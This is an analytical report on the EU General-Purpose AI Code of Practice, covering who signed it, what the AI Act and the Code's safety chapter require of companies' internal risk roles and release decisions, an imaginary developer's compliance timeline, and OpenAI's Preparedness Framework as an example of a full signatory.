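# What signatures on the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice show about compliance capacity inside AI companies

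## The Code of Practice, who signed it, and what a signature could show

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and other businesses can build them into their own products. Companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the Code on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused to sign.

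Part of the Code covers who inside a company is responsible for a model's dangers and who decides whether to put it on the market. A company that signs is therefore making commitments about its internal organisation as well as its products. The public can see which companies signed, but far less of what they did afterwards or were already doing.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text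 into images or video.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. The provider must also give businesses that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who have reserved their works from data mining, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the Act classifies the model as posing systemic risk.

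That higher category is general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure, and only a few companies have built such a model. Article 55 gives their providers four further duties: to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to track and report serious incidents; and to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the dangers as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

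A company can meet most of Article 53 with good records and a competent legal department. Article 55 requires judgements about how dangerous a model is, so the company needs someone who can make those judgements and has enough influence that the company acts on them.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission (2025) explained in its guidelines of 18 July 2025 that it could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Frontier developers replace their models often, so this later deadline mostly affects their older products.

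In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, the National Law Review reported.

### The Code's chapters and legal status

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers. Companies that help draft a rulebook can anticipate its requirements and press for text that resembles what they already do.

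The Code has twelve commitments in three chapters. The transparency chapter has one, on documentation. Signatories record facts about each model, for which the Code supplies a standard form, and keep the record for ten years. They normally have 14 days to answer requests from businesses that build on the model. The copyright chapter also has one commitment, to have a copyright policy. Its measures include rules for web crawlers and a contact point for complaints. Neither chapter covers the public summary of training content, for which the AI Office supplies a separate template.

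The other ten commitments are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory adopts a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses systemic risks, which risks it will accept and how it reduces them. Before placing a model on the market, it sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report explaining why it judges that model's risks acceptable. Other commitments cover security, serious incidents and the allocation of responsibility inside the company. Signing therefore means twelve commitments for OpenAI but can mean only two for a small firm with no model near the threshold.

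On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance by other methods. But the Code, reproduced in full in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission's guidelines contrast the Code with harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies are due to write. A provider that meets those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, whereas one that follows the Code has no such presumption and could in principle still be found in breach by the Commission.

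Signing the Code makes supervision more predictable for a company. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments a company has carried out. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the matters it covers.

### Who signed

The position of the main frontier developers, as it stood on the Commission's list in September 2026, was as follows.

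| Developer | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |
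| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

The last three rows look alike but cover different situations. Meta announced that it would not sign and gave reasons. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are simply absent from the list, which could as easily reflect indifference to the European market as an objection to the text.

A second EU code, from 2026, covers the labelling of AI-generated content and concerns different duties under the Act. The European Commission lists Meta as a signatory of that code, so reports that Meta has signed "the EU's AI code" may be accurate but refer to the labelling code rather than the Code of July 2025.

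The full list has changed more than the table shows. Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported 26 companies when the list was first published on 1 August 2025. The number then rose to 28, plus xAI. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter of 3 February, counted the same total of 29. By 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, the European Commission's list had fallen to 21 plus xAI, and it was the same in September.

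Eight names had disappeared from the list: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission's page gives no reason. The firms may have withdrawn as enforcement approached, or the Commission may have removed firms that do not provide a general-purpose model. No frontier developer left, so the change has little bearing on the companies in the table. It does suggest some caution about the total number of signatories, since more than a quarter of the 28 full signatories disappeared within six months.

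### What signing involves, and what happens without it

To sign the Code, a provider, or a company that may become one, fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office. The European Commission asks that someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, sign the form. The Commission set no deadline, though it asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025. A signatory can withdraw at any time. As the Commission describes it, the procedure involves no inspection of the company's staff, budget or existing processes.

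The Commission did not expect signatories to meet every commitment on the day they signed. The AI Office accepted that some measures, such as those for cybersecurity, would take time. It would treat a company that had not yet done everything as acting in good faith and would help it implement the rest. But the Commission's guidelines provide for fines from 2 August 2026 for providers that are not fully compliant with the Act on that date.

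After signing, a company can join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which discusses how to apply the Code consistently. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the members and that the group first met at the end of January 2026. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined and that the AI Office has to convene the group only once a year. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* dates the fourth meeting to 17 July 2026, less than six months after the first, so the group has met more often than required. Membership gives a company an early view of how the regulator interprets the Code and some chance to influence that interpretation. It also requires the company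 to send people who know the subject, which is a small but real demand on its staff.

A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but a less convenient way of meeting them. It must report to the AI Office what it has done and explain why that satisfies the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code item by item. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

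The Code thus affects even companies that refused to sign it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, discusses the Office's requests of 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He reads them as showing that the Office expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in another way. If he is right, refusing to sign saves a company less work than it might seem, because the company must then explain for itself how it complies.

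### Compliance capacity

Compliance capacity means the people, authority, money, information and procedures that a company needs to meet a legal duty reliably. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the safety chapter's commitment on internal responsibilities, lists similar resources that the responsible people should have: staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Safety teams need computing power because testing a large model means running it many times, and they have to compete for the same chips as the teams that train and sell models.

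That list should also include authority. A well-funded team that writes excellent risk assessments does little for compliance if nobody has to read them before a launch.

The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Any company can write this deadline into a policy, but meeting it is harder, especially at a weekend. Someone has to learn of the incident, recognise that it falls under the rule, find out what the model did, and have permission to tell a regulator before the company's lawyers have reached agreement.

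Capacity is also different from willingness. A company with hundreds of compliance lawyers may refuse to sign because it dislikes the text, while another may sign gladly without any staff to do the work. The list of signatories records willingness directly, but capacity can only be inferred from it, in at least three ways.

### Three readings of a signature

On the selection reading, companies signed because they could already do most of what the Code asks. They had safety teams, written frameworks and some procedure for deciding on releases, so signing committed them to little that was new. A signature would then show capacity to comply, but the EU would not have created that capacity.

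If the selection explanation is right, the important compliance arrangements should date from before July 2025, and frameworks published after that date should differ from earlier ones mainly in vocabulary and layout. Companies that declined some or all of the chapters should already have had weaker arrangements, at least in the areas those chapters cover.

The Commission describes the safety chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices, and the companies that already used those practices took part in the consultation. When a signatory's Framework closely matches the Code, the company may have written it to follow the Code, or the Code may describe what the company already did. Only dated documents from before the drafting can show which came first.

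The signature is a **cause** if it, or the law behind it, led companies to build something they lacked. The evidence would be new posts, committees, budgets or sign-offs (recorded decisions a model needs before it can go forward) that appeared after the companies knew what the Code would contain. This evidence is stronger when the new arrangement matches something found only in the Code. A published safety framework is weak evidence because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 (SB 53) also requires one from large developers. A role that only the Code describes would be stronger evidence, as would a company document that gives the Code as the reason for a new arrangement.

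Where in the company the change took place also matters. An American developer can hire a regulatory lawyer in Brussels or Dublin to fill in forms about decisions that its California office makes as before. This adds compliance capacity of a sort, but it does not strengthen the safety function, meaning the staff and committees who assess a model's dangers and can delay or block its release.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories can help show the effect of signing the Code, but not the effect of the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act binds both OpenAI, which signed, and Meta, which did not, whenever they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market. If both had built the same incident-reporting team in 2026, the comparison would show no effect from signing, even though the Act might have caused both companies to build their teams. Estimating the Act's effect requires comparisons over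 time, which are hard to interpret because other laws and the companies' own rapid growth could also explain any changes.

**Weak signal.** The third possibility is that signing was easy and so shows little. A signal is informative when it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. A degree is evidence of ability because not everybody can pass the exams. Little about signing the Code in August 2025 was hard. The form was short, fines were a year away, the AI Office had promised patience, and companies could leave at any time. BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025) reports that the Commission, in its opinion on the Code, noted that the Code contains no formal key performance indicators, so there was no agreed number that a signatory could visibly fail to meet.

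Companies that did not sign had to explain more and answer more requests, so a company that meant to stay in the European market had reason to sign whatever the state of its safety teams. Politics may have added to the pressure. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Whether or not the accusation was fair, a signature given under pressure is poor evidence that a company is ready to comply.

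If signing took little effort and showed little about a company's capacity to comply, signatories would produce documents that repeat the Code's wording without naming anyone responsible. They would make staffing and release decisions as before and submit reports late or with little detail, and some would leave as enforcement approached. The eight small firms that disappeared from the list would fit this pattern if they withdrew, but nobody outside the Commission and the firms seems to know whether they did.

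For frontier developers, the argument that a company could easily sign without the capacity to comply is strongest on the day of signing. It weakens as the commitments fall due and require more work. A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it, and must file a Model Report before putting each new model with systemic risk on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the means to check. A company that signed without capacity would then have to build some quickly, in which case signing would have led to the capacity, or risk being found out.

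These readings can all be true of one company. It might have had model-testing teams long before 2025, set up a reporting line for incidents because of the Code, and met the commitment to a "healthy risk culture" with a paragraph on its website. Evidence is therefore most useful when it concerns a single arrangement, such as a particular post, committee or sign-off, and includes the date it began and the reason the company gave for it.

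## The internal roles and decisions that the safety chapter requires

Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter concerns who inside a company is responsible for the risks of its models. Article 55 of the AI Act, the legal basis for the commitment, requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not list any posts or committees, so the organisational detail comes from the Code. Measure 8.1 covers responsibilities, 8.2 covers resources and 8.3 covers risk culture. Other commitments in the chapter set out the decisions that the responsible people must make, such as whether a model is safe enough to release.

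The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the site run by Zacherl, one of them. They therefore wrote mainly for companies large enough to have a board and several layers of management, and added simpler versions of some duties for smaller firms.

### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. These must include oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The measure describes in detail one way to assign all four, and a company that follows it is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

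**Risk oversight** means supervising the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk. In the detailed arrangement, this is the job of a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or of a separate independent body, such as a council. The Code says "management body in its supervisory function" because company law differs between countries. In an American corporation, that phrase would normally mean the board of directors, and senior executives would perform the executive function.

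The overseers supervise the company's processes, and the definition does not require them to approve a particular release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has a stricter criterion for grading companies' frameworks, which is whether a board committee oversees all decisions involving risk.

**Risk ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. The detailed arrangement assigns this to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, who delegate narrower responsibilities to the managers of particular research areas or products. These executives decide what to train and when to launch it, so they are best placed to change a plan that turns out to be dangerous. But they also tend to have the strongest reasons to want the launch to go ahead.

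**Support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners and checking on them, including by carrying out risk assessments. Under the detailed arrangement, at least one executive must have this responsibility. The Code gives a chief risk officer and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as examples. That executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk.

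This is the Code's clearest rule on the independence of the safety function. A company whose safety researchers all work under the head of research would need to give the role to an executive outside that chain of command, which could require real changes. But the rule would let a company appoint its general counsel or finance chief, who may know little about testing models, and it doesn't specify whom the executive reports to.

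**Assurance** means giving the board, or another independent body, a view on whether all these arrangements are adequate. The responsible person might be a chief audit executive or head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit department or its equivalent and, where appropriate, outside auditors. A sub-committee can also have the role.

Monitoring and assurance overlap, but an auditor is less involved in the work. Suppose a company is testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The chief risk officer's staff would assess how much help the model gives. An auditor would check whether the testers had the time and access that the company promised them in its Framework, and whether anyone changed the danger threshold after seeing the results.

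This division of labour is older than the Code. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), published the month before the Code, suggests that developers consider "three lines of defense" and cites a 2022 paper by Schuett for the idea. The first line is the research team, which reports to the chief executive. The second is risk management, under a chief risk officer who reports to the board or its risk committee. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board or its audit committee.

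These lines correspond closely to ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance in Measure 8.1, and the board above them has the oversight role. The profile goes further than the Code by giving the chief risk officer a direct reporting line to the board, which the Code requires only for the assurance role.

A developer that appointed a chief risk officer in late 2025 could therefore have taken the idea from several places. In the same study of safety frameworks, companies also earn credit for an executive risk officer and an internal audit function, so those that care about their grades have another reason to add them.

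### What is compulsory and what only creates a presumption

The compulsory part of Measure 8.1 is much looser than the detailed arrangement. A signatory must define the four responsibilities and allocate them across the levels of its organisation "as suitable" for its governance structure and complexity. Those levels are:

- the board or another suitable independent body;
- senior executives;
- the relevant operational teams;
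- internal assurance providers, "if available"; and
- external assurance providers, "if available".

A company without an internal audit department is not automatically in breach, but someone still has to provide the board with internal assurance. The ban on combining monitoring with research or product development appears only in the detailed arrangement. If a head of research also handled monitoring, the company would lose the presumption but could still try to persuade the AI Office that its structure was suitable. That may be hard for a large developer, which has plenty of other executives to choose from.

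A company benefits from the presumption only if it adopts all four parts of the detailed arrangement. The wording is still flexible, because the company follows the list "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". Small and mid-sized companies have easier versions. For example, one board member can handle oversight in place of a committee, and the board can provide assurance by periodically reviewing the company's processes itself.

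The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company cannot justify a measure by convenience alone. The glossary does not define "suitable." It defines "best practice" as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as best, which gives the supervised companies some influence over the standard. If none of the leading developers had an independent audit function, the AI Office would have difficulty calling one best practice.

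The presumption in Measure 8.1 covers only that measure, not the AI Act. A company could create every committee and position in the detailed arrangement and still break Article 55, for instance by assessing a dangerous model badly.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management bodies to oversee how it allocates resources to the people in these roles. The staff, money, information and computing power they receive must be appropriate to the risks, but the measure sets no minimum for any of them. A board could comply by reviewing the safety budget each year and recording why it thought the amount was enough, and an outsider would struggle to show that the budget was too small.

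The Code is more specific about the teams that test models. An appendix to the safety chapter lists qualifications that indicate expertise, such as a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or having designed a published and widely used evaluation. Teams need access to the model's internal workings where appropriate and to the version with the fewest safeguards, because testing a version with more safeguards may not reveal what the model can do once someone bypasses them. They also need enough computing power to repeat long tests and enough engineers to fix faults that would make the model look less capable than it is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time for most risks and methods.

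The company must describe these resources in the Model Report, so the AI Office will be able to compare developers. If one developer gave its testers four weeks and another gave them four days for a similar model, the reports should show the difference. The Code contains no comparable reporting duty for the other roles, such as the chief risk officer's staff or internal audit, although the AI Office could ask about their resources.

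Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. Neither part is easy to verify. The Code offers seven examples of indicators:

- leaders communicate the Framework clearly to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- incentives and sufficient independence discourage excessive risk-taking by the staff who assess risk;
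- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so;
- staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports;
- the company informs workers each year of its whistleblower policy; and
- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The last indicator covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment, and it protects anyone with reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. But it is an example of a healthy culture, and the measure does not separately prohibit retaliation. Dismissing a whistleblower would be strong evidence against a company under Measure 8.3, but would not necessarily break a specific commitment. The summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu lists whistleblower protections as something signatories must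 ensure, which is firmer than the Code's text.

On paper, the Code protects outside testers who publish an embarrassing result better than employees who report the same result to the AI Office. Under Measure 3.5, signatories commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the model or misusing personal data.

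Employees may have rights under the EU's whistleblower directive and Article 87 of the AI Act, which the Code leaves unaffected. But the directive works through the national laws of member states, and many of the leading developers' safety staff work in the United States. The drafters thought the existing protection inadequate and recommended in their statement that the AI Office set up its own channel for whistleblowers in AI, with anonymous communication and the same rights that national reporting channels provide.

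### The October 2026 study of Commitment 8

Phrases such as "as suitable" don't tell a company what the regulator will accept. On 28 October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's study of Commitment 8, which tries to clarify this. The catalogue entry credits the study to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and names no individual authors.

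The study examines how Commitment 8 should be interpreted and what providers should prioritise when implementing it. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. Its legal analysis uses three common methods: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also considers two general principles of EU law: proportionality, under which a duty should not go further than its aim requires, and *effet utile*, which favours readings that give a provision practical effect.

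The two principles could conflict over how a company allocates roles. Proportionality supports letting a company with 200 employees combine jobs that a company with 20,000 would separate. *Effet utile* counts against letting one executive own the risk, monitor it and then assure the board that it is under control, because the division into four responsibilities would then achieve very little.

The study also relates all three measures to best practices in other safety-critical industries, where failures can kill people. This supports reading Commitment 8 as ordinary risk management applied to a new industry. It also means that a company can recruit people who have done similar jobs elsewhere, though an auditor from another industry would still have to learn what makes a test of an AI model convincing.

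The study derives implementation priorities for each of the three measures from the legal analysis and the comparison with other industries. For Measure 8.1, it adds a detailed checklist. A compliance officer can compare the company's organisation chart with such a list more easily than with the phrase "as suitable". However, companies may then mistake the list for the whole task.

According to its abstract, the document is a report that makes practical recommendations. It does not amend the Code or add to the AI Act, and departing from its checklist does not in itself break the law. However, under one of the safety chapter's recitals (introductory statements that guide its interpretation), signatories will read the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the AI Act. If the AI Office adopted the study's reading as guidance, a signatory would find it difficult to ignore. Even without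 that step, a company would be wise to prepare an explanation for any differences between its structure and a checklist issued by the regulator's own department.

The study's publication date limits what it can explain. It appeared more than fifteen months after the Code and almost three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so companies that assigned these roles in 2025 did so without it. A company's reorganisation in 2027 along the lines of the checklist would be better evidence of EU influence than a structure that only resembles the Code.

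### Where the decisions arise

Roles matter only if the people in them take part in decisions. The safety chapter requires a company to make decisions at several points but usually doesn't specify who makes them.

The first is the Framework, which must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk and how it will update the document, including how it will determine that an update is "confirmed". The glossary defines a confirmed document as one that has received the "required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". Those procedures are the company's own, so one company could require a vote of the full board to confirm its Framework, while another could require only the agreement of a single vice-president.

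In the Framework, the company must also define measurable tiers for each risk that the Code names (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). The tiers are based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and what protections each tier would require. Whoever approves the Framework is therefore deciding, before a launch date is pressing, how much danger the company will tolerate.

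The most important decision is in Measure 4.2. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must first take measures such as adding protections, restricting access, or withholding or recalling the model, followed by another round of assessment. Because the measure covers development and use, a company may face this decision while a model is still in training or when only its own staff are using it.

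Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify in detail, in its Model Report, why it judges the risks acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. It must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. A company with no real decision procedure would have to invent one for the report or admit that it had none.

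The company must assess its Framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework or its own adherence to it is failing. In the assessment, the company considers whether its processes are good enough for the models it expects to have over the following year. It also records any times it did not follow the Framework, with the reasons, and makes a plan if the problem could recur.

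Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to keep track of its "processes, measures, and key decisions" in assessing and reducing systemic risk, so that it can show the AI Office on request that it has followed the chapter. It must also be able to justify its choice of any particular best practice or more innovative method it relies on. The company need not keep this material in one place and may assemble it when the AI Office asks, though a record assembled afterwards is less reliable than minutes written at the time.

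Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices as a remedy. Her claim seems too strong for signatories, since Measures 7.2 and 10.1 require them to explain the decision to proceed and to keep track of key decisions. But the Code does not define a key decision, so a company might record its approval of a release and leave out its earlier choice to stop testing after two weeks, which may have mattered more.

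It is also unclear how a worrying result leads to a decision. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk. Measure 8.1 identifies who should be responsible at each level, but sets no deadline for a tester to inform the chief risk officer or for that officer to inform the board.

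### Whether anyone must sign, and whether anyone can refuse

The safety chapter does not require a named person to sign the Framework, the Model Report or a decision to release a model, and it does not give safety staff a veto. The Commission asks for a senior signature when a company joins the Code, but this signature covers the company's adherence as a whole, and the person who signs need not take part in later decisions about models.

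Measure 4.2 comes closest to a veto, because it forbids the company to proceed while a risk is unacceptable. However, the prohibition binds the company as a whole, so a chief executive or head of research can decide whether a risk is acceptable, even against the chief risk officer's advice. The Code would then require a detailed justification in the Model Report. It does not expressly require the report to mention the chief risk officer's disagreement, although an honest description of how the company made the decision would probably have to include it.

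A signatory can create a stronger rule for itself, because under Measure 1.2 it commits to implementing the processes in its Framework. If the Framework requires the chief risk officer's written approval before a model goes on the market, launching without it breaks the company's commitment under the Code, and the company has to record the breach in its next Framework assessment. The company could remove the rule later, but it would have to explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the updated Framework.

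A signatory that includes a sign-off or veto in its Framework has therefore chosen to do so. The EU then has a way to hold the company to that rule, which could help a safety team even if the rule predates the Code.

### An imaginary release

Larkfield, an imaginary American developer, has signed the whole Code and is about to release its first model above the systemic-risk threshold, which it plans to put on the EU market on 2 March 2027. The company is too large for the simplified rules and has adopted the detailed arrangement in Measure 8.1.

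| Date | What happens | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Larkfield notifies the Commission that the model will pass the threshold | Legal department |
| 20 January to 19 February | Testers evaluate the model | Evaluation staff under the chief risk officer, and an independent outside evaluator |
| 2 February | Larkfield confirms its Framework | The chief risk officer drafts it; the chief executive and the board's risk committee approve it |
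| By 9 February | The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework | Legal department |
| 23 February | Larkfield determines whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed | The chief risk officer presents the assessment; the head of research and the chief executive decide |
| 2 March | The model goes on the market, and the Model Report is due | The head of product launches the model; the chief risk officer's staff deliver the report |
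| By 23 March | The full Model Report is due if Larkfield has sent only an interim one | Chief risk officer's staff |
| By 2 September | An updated Model Report is due, unless an exception applies | Evaluation staff and the chief risk officer |
| By 2 March 2028 | The Framework assessment is due | The chief risk officer's staff carry it out; internal audit checks it for the board's risk committee |

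The Code determines the deadlines. The allocation in the right-hand column is Larkfield's own, and another signatory could organise most of it differently.

Larkfield must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission (by 8 February) and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market (by 16 February), so its deadline is 8 February. A company that knows well in advance that its training run will pass the threshold may have to settle its Framework long before the launch.

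Suppose that on 12 February the testers find that the model gives more help with biological weapons than Larkfield's Framework allows without extra protections. The head of research, who owns the risk, has to add the protections, and the evaluation staff have to test whether they work. If that takes three weeks, the launch has to be postponed. If Larkfield's executives instead redefined the tier so that the model fell below it, they would have to update the Framework, explain how and why in the changelog, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The chief risk officer could object and take the matter to the board's risk committee if Larkfield's rules allowed it, but the Code would not give the officer the power to stop the launch.

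Larkfield sends the Model Report to the AI Office on 2 March, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before Larkfield can sell the model. Larkfield may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, by 23 March, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. It need not include the full evaluation results or the samples of the model's output, so customers could use the model for three weeks before the AI Office can check the evidence behind Larkfield's reasoning.

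The six-monthly update applies while the model is among Larkfield's most capable on the market. The company can skip it in any of these cases:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
- a more capable model will go on the market in less than a month; or
- the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

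Some updates cannot wait six months. If Larkfield decides in May to give the model new tools that materially undermine the earlier safety justification, it must repeat the full risk assessment and complete the updated report before releasing the change to customers. The head of product would need to involve the chief risk officer while planning the upgrade, because doing so only at the end could delay it by weeks.

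By March 2028 Larkfield has to assess its Framework. If it had promised its testers 20 business days but given them 12 for the May upgrade, it would have to record the shortfall and the reason in that assessment. Under the Code, the AI Office automatically receives the Framework and its updates but not the assessment, so it might learn of the shortfall only if it asked.

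## OpenAI, a full signatory

OpenAI signed all three chapters of the Code. It already had a written procedure for deciding whether a model was safe to release, and in May 2026 it published a second document relating its safety practices to European and Californian law. Comparing the two documents helps show which roles existed before the Code.

### Release decisions before the Code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out on 15 April, three months before the Commission published the Code, and replaced a first version from 2023. OpenAI uses it to track three dangerous capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

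Before a release, staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or recommend stronger ones.

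The group's advice is not binding, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and decides what resources the safety work receives. It can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

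The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. A release does not have to wait for the committee, so the committee's power mostly applies after the chief executive has decided.

OpenAI therefore required a sign-off from its chief executive before the Code existed. The company also committed to documenting the reports that reached the Safety Advisory Group, and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees could ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, but they could not stop a launch.

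The Code's drafters started work in autumn 2024, so early drafts could have influenced OpenAI's April 2025 document. But the influences OpenAI acknowledges in that document are other developers. It compares its two reports to an Anthropic practice and says Meta's safety framework informed its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

### The July 2025 statement

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that it intended to sign the Code if the AI Board formally approved the current version. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* gives no other condition. The Board approved the Code on 1 August. The condition protected OpenAI against signing a text that might later change or fail to count as a way of complying, and was unrelated to whether the company was ready.

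Most of the statement is about business in Europe. OpenAI described plans for data centres, partnerships with governments, a national schools programme in Estonia and funds for start-ups, and called the Code a "springboard" for European AI development. Those plans gave it a commercial reason to sign.

On safety, OpenAI wrote that signing "reinforces" measures it had pioneered over several years. It cited both versions of the Preparedness Framework, its published reports on new models and its network of outside testers, and said this work had helped to inform the Code. It announced no new post or committee. OpenAI's statement expresses the selection reading, but it also flatters the company by presenting it as a leader with no gaps to fill. The April 2025 document supports this account on release decisions, but less so on audit and reporting to regulators, which it hardly covers.

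### The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, ten months after the signing statement and about nine weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The document is both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires. The AI Office receives the full version, which may name people and procedures that the summary leaves out.

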